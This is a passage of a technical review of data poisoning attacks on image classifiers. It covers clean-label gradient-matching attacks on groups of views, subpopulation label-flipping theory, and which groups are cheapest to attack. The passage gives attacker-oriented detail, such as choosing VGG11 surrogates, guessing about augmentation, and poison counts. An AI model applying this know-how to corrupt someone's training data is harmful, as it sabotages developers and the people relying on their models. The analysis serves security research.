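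The choice of species may also have affected the results. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues took their targets from the 20 species that the clean model classified best. This kept natural errors from counting as successes, which is useful because the bird table has no figures for unpoisoned models. Evidence from single images suggests that it also made the attack harder. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against CIFAR-10 images that clean models classified reliably and images they often got wrong. The average success rate was as low as 47.28 per cent for some of the attacker's classes on the reliably classified images, compared with 93.83 per cent on the others.

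By that evidence, the attack might have done better on species the model recognises less well. But species the model recognises well may also look more uniform at 32 by 32 pixels, which would help the attack carry over from one bird to another. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Larger images and household objects

Chen and colleagues also attacked models trained on 100 ImageNet classes, whose images are much larger than CIFAR-10's. They lowered the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 8 and retrained the surrogate twice instead of four times. The success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 56.16 per cent with the product and 48.41 per cent with cosine distance. Euclidean distance, which had done well on CIFAR-10, reached only 16.53 per cent.

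The attacker altered 0.5 per cent of this training set, half the share he altered in CIFAR-10. But clean-label poisons all come from the attacker's class, and each of the 100 classes makes up only about 1 per cent of the data, so he altered about half the images in that class. For an attacker who plants pictures on the web, the share of the class may matter more than the overall share, because he would have to supply about half the pictures the developer collects for that class.

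The researchers chose five target cars that the clean model classified as "sports car" from every angle. ImageNet has overlapping classes, such as "convertible", and clean models classified some of the other cars differently from different angles. The selection makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out cars whose classification already depends on the viewpoint.

On the complete ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the researchers ran a single trial against a car and report a success rate of 99.21 per cent. They say they used the same settings as on the subset, except that they retrained the surrogate only once. The share of altered images must also have been smaller, because the poisons can come from only one class, and half a per cent of the complete dataset is as many images as five classes contain.

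Surprisingly, the attack worked almost perfectly on the complete dataset after averaging 56 per cent on a tenth of the classes. The larger training set may have made the model more vulnerable, but a single trial is weak evidence for that. Xu and colleagues tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes classified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, and trained eight models for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44 per cent succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of the trials. With attacks varying this much, one trial can easily give a result near 100 per cent when the average is much lower.

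Chen and colleagues photographed each of five household objects from different angles in two scenes, to vary the background and lighting as well as the viewpoint. They gave the attacker ten pictures from each scene and tested on the rest.

With models trained on the 100 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 54.92 per cent, compared with zero without poison. In a single trial on the complete ImageNet, the attack succeeded on every test picture. The attack can therefore work on two backgrounds at once, but the attacker had examples of both. Giving the attacker pictures from only one scene and testing on the other would have been closer to a case where an attacker photographs a stop sign on a sunny afternoon and needs the model to misread it at night.

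### When the attacker does not know the victim's network

In the results so far, the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Chen and colleagues tested the attack without this knowledge by building the poisons on one network and training another on them. LeViT-384, the newest network in this comparison, combines convolutions with attention layers, which let each part of an image affect how the network processes every other part. The table shows the success rate on cars with the product as the loss. The last column averages the three cases in which the architectures differ.

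| Attacker's surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: LeViT-384 | Mean when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 40.78% | 17.18% | 10.10% | 22.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.68% | 81.87% | 30.60% | 15.70% | 35.7% |
| VGG11 | 80.17% | 74.42% | 84.44% | 61.09% | 71.9% |
| LeViT-384 | 32.89% | 14.03% | 57.32% | 81.97% | 34.7% |

The average success rate over all 12 mismatched pairs is 41 per cent, less than half the rate for a matched ResNet-18. Poisons from VGG11 did far better than the rest. Chen and colleagues used this network for their main transfer results, and an attacker who reads their paper can do the same. They note that VGG11 lacks the shortcut connections between layers that ResNet-18 has, but they do not test whether this explains the difference.

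The attack succeeded 41.03 per cent of the time against Swin V2, a more modern network built around attention. The researchers trained a reduced version of Swin V2 on CIFAR-10, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against the large pretrained vision models that developers use today.

With VGG11 as the surrogate, the product averaged 71.89 per cent on other architectures, compared with 67.77 per cent for Euclidean distance and 51.31 per cent for cosine distance. The product's advantage over Euclidean distance came almost entirely from ResNet-18. On MobileNet-V2 the two were nearly equal, at 74.42 and 74.20 per cent.

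All of these tests assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data and trains his surrogate on the same images. The single-image attack in *Bullseye Polytope* was much weaker when the surrogate and victim had separate training sets, so this assumption could matter as much as the architecture.

### When the attacker guesses wrong about flips and crops

Data augmentation, here the random flips and crops of training images, made an even larger difference on ResNet-18:

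| Attacker uses augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| Yes | No | 12.14% | 29.13% | 33.57% |
| No | Yes | 38.76% | 66.09% | 62.88% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 81.17% | 79.42% |

If the attacker prepares for flips and crops and the victim does not use them, the success rate with the product falls from 90.13 to 33.57 per cent. If the attacker leaves them out, the success rate is 62.88 or 79.42 per cent, depending on whether the victim uses them. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings should leave out augmentation.

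This is the cautious choice, but it does not give the highest average for every attacker. Let $q$ be the probability that the victim uses augmentation. Preparing for it gives the higher expected success rate if

$$90.13\,q+33.57\,(1-q)>62.88\,q+79.42\,(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.63. Flips and crops are so common in training image classifiers that many attackers could reasonably bet on them.

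Chen and colleagues also write that differences in training settings will not affect the poisons as long as the attacker makes them on a fully trained surrogate. They write this after training the victim on the complete ImageNet for 120 epochs and the surrogate for 60. The claim may be true of the number of epochs, but the augmentation tests show that it is not true of training settings in general.

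On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the success rate with the product fell from 56.16 to 26.54 per cent when neither side used augmentation. A correct guess by the attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

### Fewer poisons, smaller changes and fewer photographs

Chen and colleagues varied the attacker's resources one at a time for both cars and birds. The attack succeeded more often with more poisons, but they still consider it effective when the attacker alters only 0.2 per cent of the training set, or 100 CIFAR-10 images. Using fewer poisons reduced the success rate more for birds than for cars, so a single object is a more realistic target than a species for an attacker who can poison only a few images.

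The limit on pixel changes mattered more than the number of poisons. The attack worked reasonably well only when the attacker could change colour values by 8 or more. Below that, each poison apparently cannot carry enough of the target's gradient, so the attacker has to choose between visible noise and frequent failure. The noise is easier to see on small images, where changes of 16 colour steps can show up as speckles across plain sky.

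The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker had more photographs, as in *Bullseye Polytope*. Digitally transformed copies lowered the success rate, so someone attacking a real object would gain more from taking new photographs than from editing existing ones.

### Why the results do not carry over to single images

The losses rank differently when the target is a single image. Chen and colleagues tested them on the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, an older set of standard conditions for comparing poisoning attacks. The attacker used ResNet-18 surrogates throughout, so the results for the other two networks also measure transfer:

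| Loss | Surrogates | Retraining | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 1 | No | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | No | 19% | 7% | 30% | 18.67% |
| Product | 1 | No | 52% | 42% | 20% | 38.00% |
| Product | 1 | Yes | 38% | 27% | 6% | 23.67% |
| Cosine distance | 4 | No | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Product | 4 | No | 61% | 57% | 19% | 45.67% |

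Euclidean distance beat cosine distance on cars and birds but did worse here, except when the victim used VGG11. Retraining the surrogate, which helped in attacks on groups, lowered the success rate on all three networks. Without retraining, the product did better than cosine distance on every network, so its advantage extends beyond attacks on groups.

An attacker who tuned his method on single images would therefore choose badly for a group. He would leave out retraining and might prefer cosine to Euclidean distance, and both choices lower his success on cars. A defender who estimates the danger to a group from single-image benchmarks would also misjudge it. The highest rate in this table is 61 per cent, while the attack on ResNet-18 with ten known views reached 90 per cent. The experiments have different targets and conditions, so the gap does not mean that groups are generally easier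 to attack.

### Replications and later work

No independent team appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' experiments, although their code is public. Later work on clean-label poisoning has mostly focused on the older attacks. For example, Chen and colleagues' method is not among the three attacks that *SAGE* treats as representative.

The closest follow-up, by Xu and colleagues, studies single images and does not test whether poisons carry over to new views. Its main criticism, that an average over random targets hides how an attack does on the hardest ones, also applies to groups. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the hardest targets separately. For the cars on the ImageNet subset, an average of 56 per cent could mean that the attack works about half the time on each of the five, or that it nearly always works on three and rarely on the other two. In the second case, the average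 would help an attacker with one particular car in mind estimate his chances only if he knew which kind of target it was.

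## Why does the effect spread to unseen members of the group?

The victim's model never trains on the inputs the attacker wants it to get wrong, so training on the poisons must also change its predictions on those inputs. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this effect to local dependence when the poisons are mislabelled. Local dependence is a learner's tendency to base its prediction for each input on training examples from the same subpopulation. For clean-label poisons, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to similar gradients. If an unseen view of a car has nearly the same gradient as the known views, a training step that lowers the loss on the known views also lowers it on the unseen one.

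### Feldman's mixture of small groups

The idea of local dependence comes from research on memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked why neural networks fit almost every label in their training sets, including labels that seem useless for new inputs. In his model, the data are a mixture of $N$ subpopulations $M_1,\dots,M_N$ with frequencies $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$:

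$$M(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,M_i(x)$$

Subpopulations do not overlap, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. For example, photographs of birds can be divided into subpopulations by species and perspective. A few of these combinations are common and most are rare, so their frequencies have a long tail.

A training set drawn from such a mixture contains many groups with a single example. The learner cannot distinguish an outlier from an example of a group that will appear again. Fitting the label does little harm in the first case and improves predictions for the whole group in the second, so the best policy is to fit all these examples. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones from their group. With ten classes, a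 learner that did not fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 per cent.

The argument requires that fitting one example also changes the model's answers for the rest of its group. Feldman calls this property coupling. Let $h$ be the trained model, $x$ a training example, $x'$ a random member of the same subpopulation, and $\ell$ the number of training examples from that subpopulation. The learner is coupled with strength $\lambda_\ell$ if

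$$\mathrm{TV}\big(h(x),\,h(x')\big)\le 1-\lambda_\ell$$

TV is the total variation distance between two probability distributions. With two classes, it is the difference between their probabilities for either class. Suppose that, over many training runs, the model applies the label "speed limit" to a certain training photograph of a stop sign 90 per cent of the time, and to a random view of the same sign 70 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.2, so the coupling strength can be at most 0.8.

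A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has a coupling strength of 1 if every group is compact and far from the others. Feldman also shows coupling for linear classifiers with many input dimensions, if the groups are sufficiently uncorrelated. For deep networks, he argues only by analogy that they probably show coupling too, because their last hidden layer behaves somewhat like both kinds of classifier.

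In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for direct evidence by estimating how much each training example affects a model's answers on that example and on test examples. Networks memorised some outliers and wrong labels, but they also memorised examples that made them noticeably more accurate on visually similar test examples. One label can therefore affect unseen inputs, which an attack on a group requires. But these findings concern pairs of similar images in ordinary data, whereas an attacker has to change the answer for a whole group that also has correctly labelled examples.

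*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) notes that Feldman proves what a learner loses by not memorising but gives no conditions under which it will succeed. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the result applies to typical datasets. Feldman's theory also assumes that few labels are wrong. He writes that if a mislabelled example comes from a group with many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. His argument therefore gives a learner a reason to memorise a lone label in a rare group but not a few wrong labels in a large group, where the attacker has to outweigh the correct labels.

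### Outvoting the smallest group

Jagielski and colleagues simplify Feldman's model to work out how many poisons this takes. They assume two classes and a learner that knows which subpopulation each input belongs to. The learner returns one label per subpopulation, based only on the labels of that subpopulation's training examples. If it also minimizes training errors, it must choose the majority label in each subpopulation.

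Their Theorem 7.1 states that for any training set of $n$ examples from $k$ subpopulations, there is an attack with at most $n/k$ poisons after which every such learner returns its original classifier with a probability below one half. The proof is short:

1. The average group has $n/k$ examples, so the smallest has at most $n/k$.
2. The attacker adds a copy of each example in the smallest group with the opposite label.
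3. The group now has equally many labels of each kind. The learner would see exactly the same data if the poisons were genuine and the genuine examples were poisons, so it cannot tell which labels to believe.

With 50,000 examples in 100 groups, at most 500 poisons suffice, or 1 per cent of the clean training set.

This attack produces a tie. A learner that breaks ties at random will keep its original answer with probability one half, so the attacker needs one more poisoned example for a majority. The attacker needs fewer if the group's labels already disagree. If 450 of 500 examples have one label and 50 have the other, adding 401 examples with the rarer label gives it a majority of one.

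The bound of $n/k$ is generous when some groups are much rarer than others. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the smallest subpopulation, meaning its share of the data distribution. The theorem's second statement is that fewer than $2\alpha n$ poisons suffice with a probability of at least $1-\exp(-\alpha n/2)$. On average the training set contains $\alpha n$ examples of the group, and the attack needs more than $2\alpha n$ poisons only if chance has at least doubled that number. For $n=50{,}000$:

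| Weight of the smallest group | Average number of examples | Poisons that suffice | Probability in the theorem | Probability with the usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | Fewer than 100 | At least $1-\exp(-25)$ | At least $1-\exp(-16.7)$ |
| 0.0001 | 5 | Fewer than 10 | At least 0.92 | At least 0.81 |

The last column corrects an apparent slip in the proof, which relies on a Chernoff bound, a limit on the chance that a random count far exceeds its mean $\mu$. The usual form, which *Fragile Giants* also uses, is

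$$\Pr\big[X>(1+\delta)\mu\big]<\exp\Big(-\frac{\delta^2\mu}{2+\delta}\Big)$$

Jagielski and colleagues print $2\delta$ instead of $2+\delta$ in the denominator of the bound's exponent. With $\delta=1$ and $\mu=\alpha n$, the exponent should be $-\alpha n/3$. At a weight of 0.001, the exact chance of more than 100 examples is about 1.5 in ten billion, roughly eleven times the printed bound of $\exp(-25)$. The printed bound is therefore slightly too strong, but the error makes no practical difference. At a weight of 0.0001, the exact chance of ten examples or fewer is 98.6 per cent, higher than either bound guarantees.

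The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's data. The learner only counts labels, so any mislabelled members of the group will work, and the attacker can estimate the group's size from his auxiliary dataset. But an attack on a group with a weight of 0.0001 affects only one input in 10,000, and an attacker who wants to target a particular stop sign gets no guarantee unless that sign is the smallest group.

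Jagielski and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result for defences, because no algorithm can break the tie using the training labels alone. They add that people could break it with a carefully labelled validation set that includes the group.

### Flipping labels in any group

*Fragile Giants* extends the result in two ways. It covers any subpopulation, and it defines learners that depend on their groups only partly. A learner is $\delta$-local if, for every training example $x$ and a random member $x'$ of its subpopulation,

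$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\le\delta$$

where $f$ is the trained classifier. This is Feldman's coupling with $\delta$ in place of $1-\lambda_\ell$, except that $\delta$ does not vary with the number of examples. The learner in the stop-sign example, with probabilities of 90 and 70 per cent, could be 0.2-local but not 0.1-local. If $\delta=0$ and the learner makes as few training errors as possible, it follows the majority label of each group, as in the theorem by Jagielski and colleagues.

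For $\delta=0$, the researchers prove that an attacker can make the learner misclassify any chosen subpopulation by flipping labels already in the training set. For a subpopulation of weight $\gamma_i$, they give the attack size as $2\gamma_i n$ and its probability of success as $1-\exp(-9\gamma_i n/5)$.

The attack size of $2\gamma_i n$ is about twice the number of labels in the group. With 50,000 examples and a weight of 0.01, the group has about 500 members, but the theorem uses 1,000 flips. The proof requires the attacker to flip only more than half of the group's labels, and $2\gamma_i n$ flips are enough as long as the group has fewer than $4\gamma_i n$ members. The Chernoff bound with $\delta=3$ bounds the chance that the group is larger. The 1,000 flips are therefore an upper limit, enough for a group of nearly 2,000, four times the expected size.

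For a group of 500 with unanimous labels, flipping 251 labels is enough. An attacker who must fix the number in advance could choose 301, which is enough for any group of up to 600 members. By the same Chernoff bound with $\delta=0.2$, this suffices with a probability of at least 99.98 per cent. But an attacker who can edit the training set can presumably count the group, which makes the bound unnecessary.

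The researchers expect the conclusion to hold for small positive values of $\delta$ as well, but they do not prove it. Part of the argument still applies. If the model gives a poisoned training example its wrong label with probability $q$, it gives a random member of the group that label with probability at least $q-\delta$. The majority step no longer works, because a learner with $\delta$ above 0 may give different members different labels and so make few training errors without choosing one label for the whole group.

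### Why no group fell to zero accuracy

No group in the label-flipping experiments fell to zero accuracy at a poisoning rate of 2, although a majority vote would have produced that result. Jagielski and colleagues mention this as a sign that the theorem may not reflect practice.

A problem within the theory may explain part of the gap. *Fragile Giants* cites memorisation as a reason to expect local dependence in large neural networks. But a network that memorises every label in a poisoned group gives some members one label and some the other, so its predictions don't depend only on the group. Suppose such a network gives a random unseen member the wrong label with probability $q$. The total variation distance is then $q$ for the clean training examples and $1-q$ for the poisons. One of these is at least 0.5, so the network cannot be $\delta$-local for any $\delta$ below 0.5. Feldman's model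 avoids the problem because all members of a group have the same label.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest example of a learner that memorises everything. If the poisons are ordinary members of the group, the chance that an unseen member's nearest neighbour in the group is a poison equals the poisons' share of the group. The damage then grows steadily with the poisoning rate, with no jump at the majority. The table compares both rules with the measured damage for the fine-tuned VGG-16, averaged over its ten worst CIFAR-10 clusters:

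| Poisoning rate | Majority label | Nearest neighbour | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 50% (tie) | 50% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 51.1% |

The nearest-neighbour rule comes closer at rates of 0.5 and 2, but it does not explain why there is no increase between 1 and 2. The table also covers only the ten most damaged of the 100 clusters, so a typical cluster would lose less accuracy.

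Correct labels in neighbouring groups probably limit the damage. In a synthetic test in *Fragile Giants*, these labels kept a simple model's decision boundary almost unchanged when the attacker poisoned one group. They would not affect a strictly local learner's predictions for the poisoned group.

The size of the group should not matter under a majority vote either, as long as the poisoning rate stays the same. But *Fragile Giants* found average damage of only 4 and 9 per cent in the smallest groups of its text and face datasets, even at higher poisoning rates. The paper defined these groups by annotations, so the networks may not have treated each group as a unit. In that case, the learner was not locally dependent with respect to the attacker's target groups.

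Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof by Li and colleagues that certain shallow, wide networks assign one class to each cluster of inputs, provided not too many labels are wrong. At a poisoning rate of 1, half of the group's labels are wrong, which may well exceed that limit.

### From groups to gradients

Strict local dependence cannot explain clean-label attacks. In the road-sign example, the poisons are correctly labelled speed-limit signs, and the stop sign's own group contains no wrong labels, so a learner that used only that group would be unaffected. Geiping and colleagues found no overlap between the features of the poisons and those of the target in a model trained on their gradient-matching poisons, so feature similarity would not place those poisons in the target's group either.

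Gradients provide an explanation that does not depend on group membership. The simplest case is a network in which only the last layer changes. Suppose the model takes one training step on an example $x_p$, to whose label it currently gives the probability $p$. For any other input $x$, the score of that label rises by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\;\phi(x_p)\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Take a mislabelled stop sign with the features (6, 1), an unseen view of it with the features (5, 2), and an unrelated image with the features (0, 5). With a learning rate of 0.1 and $p$ close to 0, the wrong label's score rises by about 3.2 for the unseen view and 0.5 for the unrelated image. The effect is strongest for similar inputs, as under local dependence, but it has no sharp edge. This also helps to explain collateral damage, since inputs outside the group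 move a little too unless their own correctly labelled examples pull them back.

When training updates all layers, the features change too, so the formula must use the gradients of the whole network. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss for input $x$ with the attacker's label, and $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisons. A gradient descent step on the poisons with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $x$ by about $-\eta\,g(x)\cdot g_p$. The step therefore lowers this loss for every input whose gradient is less than 90 degrees from $g_p$, whether or not the attacker has that input.

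### Why a longer gradient has more effect

Chen and colleagues use this approximation to argue that poisons should match the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction. Their Proposition 1 compares two sets of poisons with average gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Let $g_t$ be the mean gradient of the known members. The proposition has three conditions:

- Both poison gradients have the same cosine $c>0$ with $g_t$, so they match its direction equally well.
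- $g_2$ is closer to $g_t$ in Euclidean distance.
- $g_1$ is shorter than $c\,\|g_t\|$.

These conditions make $g_2$ the longer of the two. For a poison gradient of length $r$, the squared distance to $g_t$ is $\|g_t\|^2-2c\,\|g_t\|\,r+r^2$, which is smallest at $r=c\,\|g_t\|$. If the target gradient has length 10 and the cosine is 0.6, the minimum is at length 6. The squared distance is 80 for a poison gradient of length 2 and 65 for one of length 5. At this cosine, an attacker starting from a length below 6 can get closer only by making the gradient longer.

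Now take an unseen input $x$ and write its gradient as $g(x)=g_t+d$, where $d$ is its deviation from the mean. The step along $g_2$ lowers the loss on $x$ further than the step along $g_1$ if

$$g(x)\cdot(g_2-g_1)=g_t\cdot(g_2-g_1)+d\cdot(g_2-g_1)>0$$

The first term on the right equals $c\,\|g_t\|\,(\|g_2\|-\|g_1\|)$, which is positive. The second is negative if $d$ points the wrong way, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is never below $-\|d\|\,\|g_2-g_1\|$. The sum is therefore positive whenever

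$$\|d\|<\frac{g_t\cdot(g_2-g_1)}{\|g_2-g_1\|}$$

The right-hand side is the radius of a ball around $g_t$. The longer poison gradient helps the attacker more on every input whose gradient lies inside this ball.

If the two poison gradients point in the same direction, the radius simplifies to $c\,\|g_t\|$, or 6 in the example. Let $g_t=(10,0)$, $g_1=(1.2,1.6)$ and $g_2=(3,4)$, so that the poison gradients have lengths 2 and 5. The last two columns show the dot products, which are proportional to the fall in loss:

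| Input's gradient | Distance from $g_t$ | With $g_1$ | With $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| (10, −5) | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| (10, −8) | 8 | −0.8 | −2 |
| (10, 8) | 8 | 24.8 | 62 |

The first two inputs lie inside the ball, and the longer gradient helps with both. The third lies outside, where the longer gradient raises the loss more. The last also lies outside but deviates in a helpful direction, so the attack can reach some inputs outside the ball.

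The proposition is almost obvious in this case. Two gradients with the same direction differ only in length, here by a factor of 2.5, so the longer one has the same effect as the shorter one, but larger. The radius of 6 is the distance within which the step is certain to help.

Equal cosines do not imply equal directions, however, and the ball shrinks if the directions differ. With $g_2=(3,-4)$, the cosine is still 0.6 and the length still 5, but the radius falls to about 3.1. (The title of the paper's appendix refers to a "smaller gradient magnitude", which is the opposite of what the proof shows. It presumably means a smaller difference in magnitude.)

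### One step and a whole training run

The proposition covers a single step from one set of parameters, but the victim takes thousands. After the first step, the models trained on the two sets of poisons have different parameters, so the conditions would have to hold again for each. The proof by Geiping and colleagues covers many steps but assumes that the gradients stay aligned.

Geiping and colleagues chose to match the direction of gradients rather than their length, because lengths vary so much during training that no set of poisons could match them throughout. The difference in length that Chen and colleagues want to correct is also absent at the start of training. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 0.1, so the gradient is about as long for a correctly labelled image as for a mislabelled one. Gradients for correctly labelled images become short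 only once the model has learned to recognise those images. Matching length therefore probably matters most later in training, when the parameters are more like those of the surrogate.

The proposition also assumes that the victim trains only on the poisons. In practice they make up only 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, so a batch of 128 images contains one or two. To a first approximation, the other images add the same amount to the change in loss for both sets of poisons, so the comparison still holds. But the loss on the target may rise if the clean images raise it by more than the poisons lower it. Chen and colleagues also give this as a practical reason to want long poison gradients.

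Their proof ignores the error of the first-order approximation. That error grows with the square of the step's length, so a gradient of length 5 has 6.25 times the error of a gradient of length 2 in the same direction, but only 2.5 times the estimated benefit. The approximation is therefore least reliable for long gradients, which are the ones it is used to argue for.

The size of the ball depends on the cosine $c$. Chen and colleagues call $c$ "close to 1" and conclude from this that the effect can reach a very large area around the target, but their proof requires only that $c$ be positive. If the target gradient has length 10, the radius is 9 when $c$ is 0.9 and 2 when $c$ is 0.2.

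Chen and colleagues found that poisons made with different losses differed in direction as well as length, which violates the proposition's first condition. The product usually had a higher success rate than the normalised sum. It matched the direction better, although the normalised sum reached a smaller Euclidean distance, which suggests that this distance was not what mattered most. Matching length seems to help only as long as it does not make the direction much less accurate. That could also be why Euclidean distance alone did so badly on ImageNet.

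### Thirty similar targets and thirty random ones

The remaining premise is that the group's gradients lie close together. Chen and colleagues assume this for views of one object. If it fails, matching the mean gradient affects each target less as the number of targets grows. With 30 gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the mean has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, with each of them. A perfect match to the mean would then affect each target less than a fifth as much as a gradient of the same length aimed at that target alone. Each target's gradient is also more than five times as far from the mean as the mean is long, so it is well outside the ball for any cosine.

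An attack on 30 similar targets should therefore work better than one on 30 unrelated targets. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with the gradient-matching attack Witches' Brew. They used a clean model to cluster the CIFAR-10 images within each class, then compared attacks on 30 targets from a single cluster with attacks on 30 random targets from a single class. They ran 24 attacks of each kind with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16, and trained eight models for each attack.

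On average, the models misclassified 13.4 per cent of the clustered targets and 7.2 per cent of the random ones, or about four and two of the 30. Jagielski and colleagues report averages for the best attack, the best five, the best ten and all 24, from which one can work out how the success was distributed:

| Attacks, ranked by success | Random targets | Clustered targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 30.0% | 95.1% |
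| 2nd to 5th | 11.6% | 24.0% |
| 6th to 10th | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| 11th to 24th | 4.2% | 4.1% |

All of the advantage comes from the ten most successful attacks; in the other 14, the clustered targets were no easier to attack than the random ones. Similar features were evidently not enough to make a group easy to attack. One cluster also accounts for much of the difference. Without the best attack of each kind, the averages are 9.8 per cent for clustered targets and 6.2 per cent for random ones.

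Some clusters may consist of images that are hard for the model to classify, which would make them easy targets whether or not they resemble one another. This could explain the 95.1 per cent for the best cluster. It is less likely to explain the higher average, because clusters of easy images would cancel the effect, at least if the researchers chose a representative set of clusters. Chance could also have produced the difference between the averages, which is at most about one and a half standard errors. But the experiment with dog photographs, in which a different attack also did better on clustered targets, makes chance a less likely explanation.

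Both experiments used targets that the attacker already had, so they do not establish that the effect reaches inputs the attacker has never seen. They are evidence that one set of poisons can affect many similar inputs at once, which is necessary for the effect to spread. A more direct test would measure the gradients of unseen members during the victim's training and check whether the poisoned model misclassifies mainly those whose gradients stay close to the mean gradient of the known members. Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report these measurements.

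## Which groups and which models are easiest to attack?

In the label-flipping experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the same amount of poison per group member sharply reduced the model's accuracy on some groups and barely affected it on others. Rose, Suya and Evans investigated why in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They measured the difficulty of an attack as the number of poisons it needs divided by the number of clean training examples. An attack that needs 100 poisons against a training set of 2,000 has a difficulty of 0.05.

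### Attacks on a straight boundary

Most of their datasets are artificial and have only two features, so each can be drawn as two clouds of points on a plane, one per class. The researchers generated 1,430 of these datasets by varying the distance between the clouds and the share of points with random labels. The victim's model is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a straight line. They used k-means to divide each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the negatively labeled points in each cluster as a group. The clean model already misclassified at least half of the points in 9,591 groups, which left 12,317 groups to attack.

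The attacker in these experiments chooses the features of each poison as well as its label, and he knows the victim's training data and method. His attack steers the victim towards a target model, meaning a model that already makes the mistakes he wants:

1. He trains many models on data with flipped labels. For each of several error rates on the group, from 50 to 100 per cent, he keeps the model with the lowest loss on the clean data as a possible target.
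2. He picks a target and trains a model on the clean data plus the poisons he has so far. He then finds the point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, and adds it as a poison.
3. He repeats step 2 until the model misclassifies half of the group's test members.

The researchers tried every target model and counted the successful attack that used the fewest poisons. The choice of target can greatly affect how many poisons are needed. For one group, the attack took 87 poisons with a good target and 647 with a target that had a higher loss on the clean data, because many of the poisons went into reproducing mistakes the attacker didn't need.

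When the two classes overlapped or many labels were random, almost every group was easy to attack. The hardest group in one such dataset needed 70 poisons for 2,000 clean points. When a line separated the classes well, the difficulty varied much more. Within a single dataset, the number of poisons needed ranged from just over 5 per cent of the training set to just under 36 per cent.

Noisy data do little to hold a model's decision boundary in place. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier interactive article by the same three researchers, shows a dataset with completely random labels. It has 1,037 negative points and 963 positive ones, so the clean model labels every point negative. An attacker who added 75 positive points would reverse that majority, but the model might then label every point positive. The measure of difficulty does not include collateral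 damage, so some of the attacks on noisy data that needed few poisoning points may have changed the model's answers far outside the group.

### Why a small loss difference makes a group cheap

The loss difference best predicted how hard a group was to attack. It is the gap in loss on the clean training data between the clean model and a model that misclassifies the group.

Let $\theta_c$ be the clean model, $\theta_t$ the target model, $D$ the clean training set and $D_p$ the poisons, and let $L$ be a model's total loss on a set. A victim who minimises the total loss will prefer the target model to the clean one only if

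$$L(\theta_t;D)-L(\theta_c;D)\;<\;L(\theta_c;D_p)-L(\theta_t;D_p)$$

The left side is the loss difference, and the right side is how much better the target model fits the poisons. Each poison adds only a limited amount to the right side, so a larger loss difference requires more poisons.

Suppose the loss is 0 for every point a model gets right and 2 for every point it gets wrong. Two groups have 50 members each, and the clean model classifies both perfectly. One group lies at the edge of its class, where a line can cut it off and take only five other points with it. The other lies in the middle, and any line that cuts it off also takes 300 of its neighbours:

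| | Group at the edge | Group in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Group members the target model gets wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Other points it gets wrong | 5 | 300 |
| Loss difference | 110 | 700 |
| Poisons needed, if each adds 2 to the right side | 56 | 351 |

The groups are the same size, but attacking the one in the middle takes six times as many poisons because its neighbours keep the boundary from moving. The figures are minimums for these two target models. The attacker would need more poisons if training finds a third model that fits the mixture better than either the clean model or the target.

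In real examples from the interactive article, an attack on a group at the edge of a cluster was easy, while one on a group in the middle took more than 800 poisons.

Rose and colleagues compared the loss difference with three simpler properties: the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, and the group's size. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. Accuracy and distance from the boundary are not enough to predict difficulty. In one dataset, the clean model classified two groups perfectly, and the groups were similar in size and distance from the boundary, yet one needed twice as many poisons as the other.

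Part of this correlation comes from the choice of attack. According to the theory behind the attack, the loss difference governs how quickly the victim's model approaches the target, so an experiment with plain label flipping might find a weaker correlation. Computing the loss difference also requires first training models that misclassify the group.

### Groups that look alike on paper

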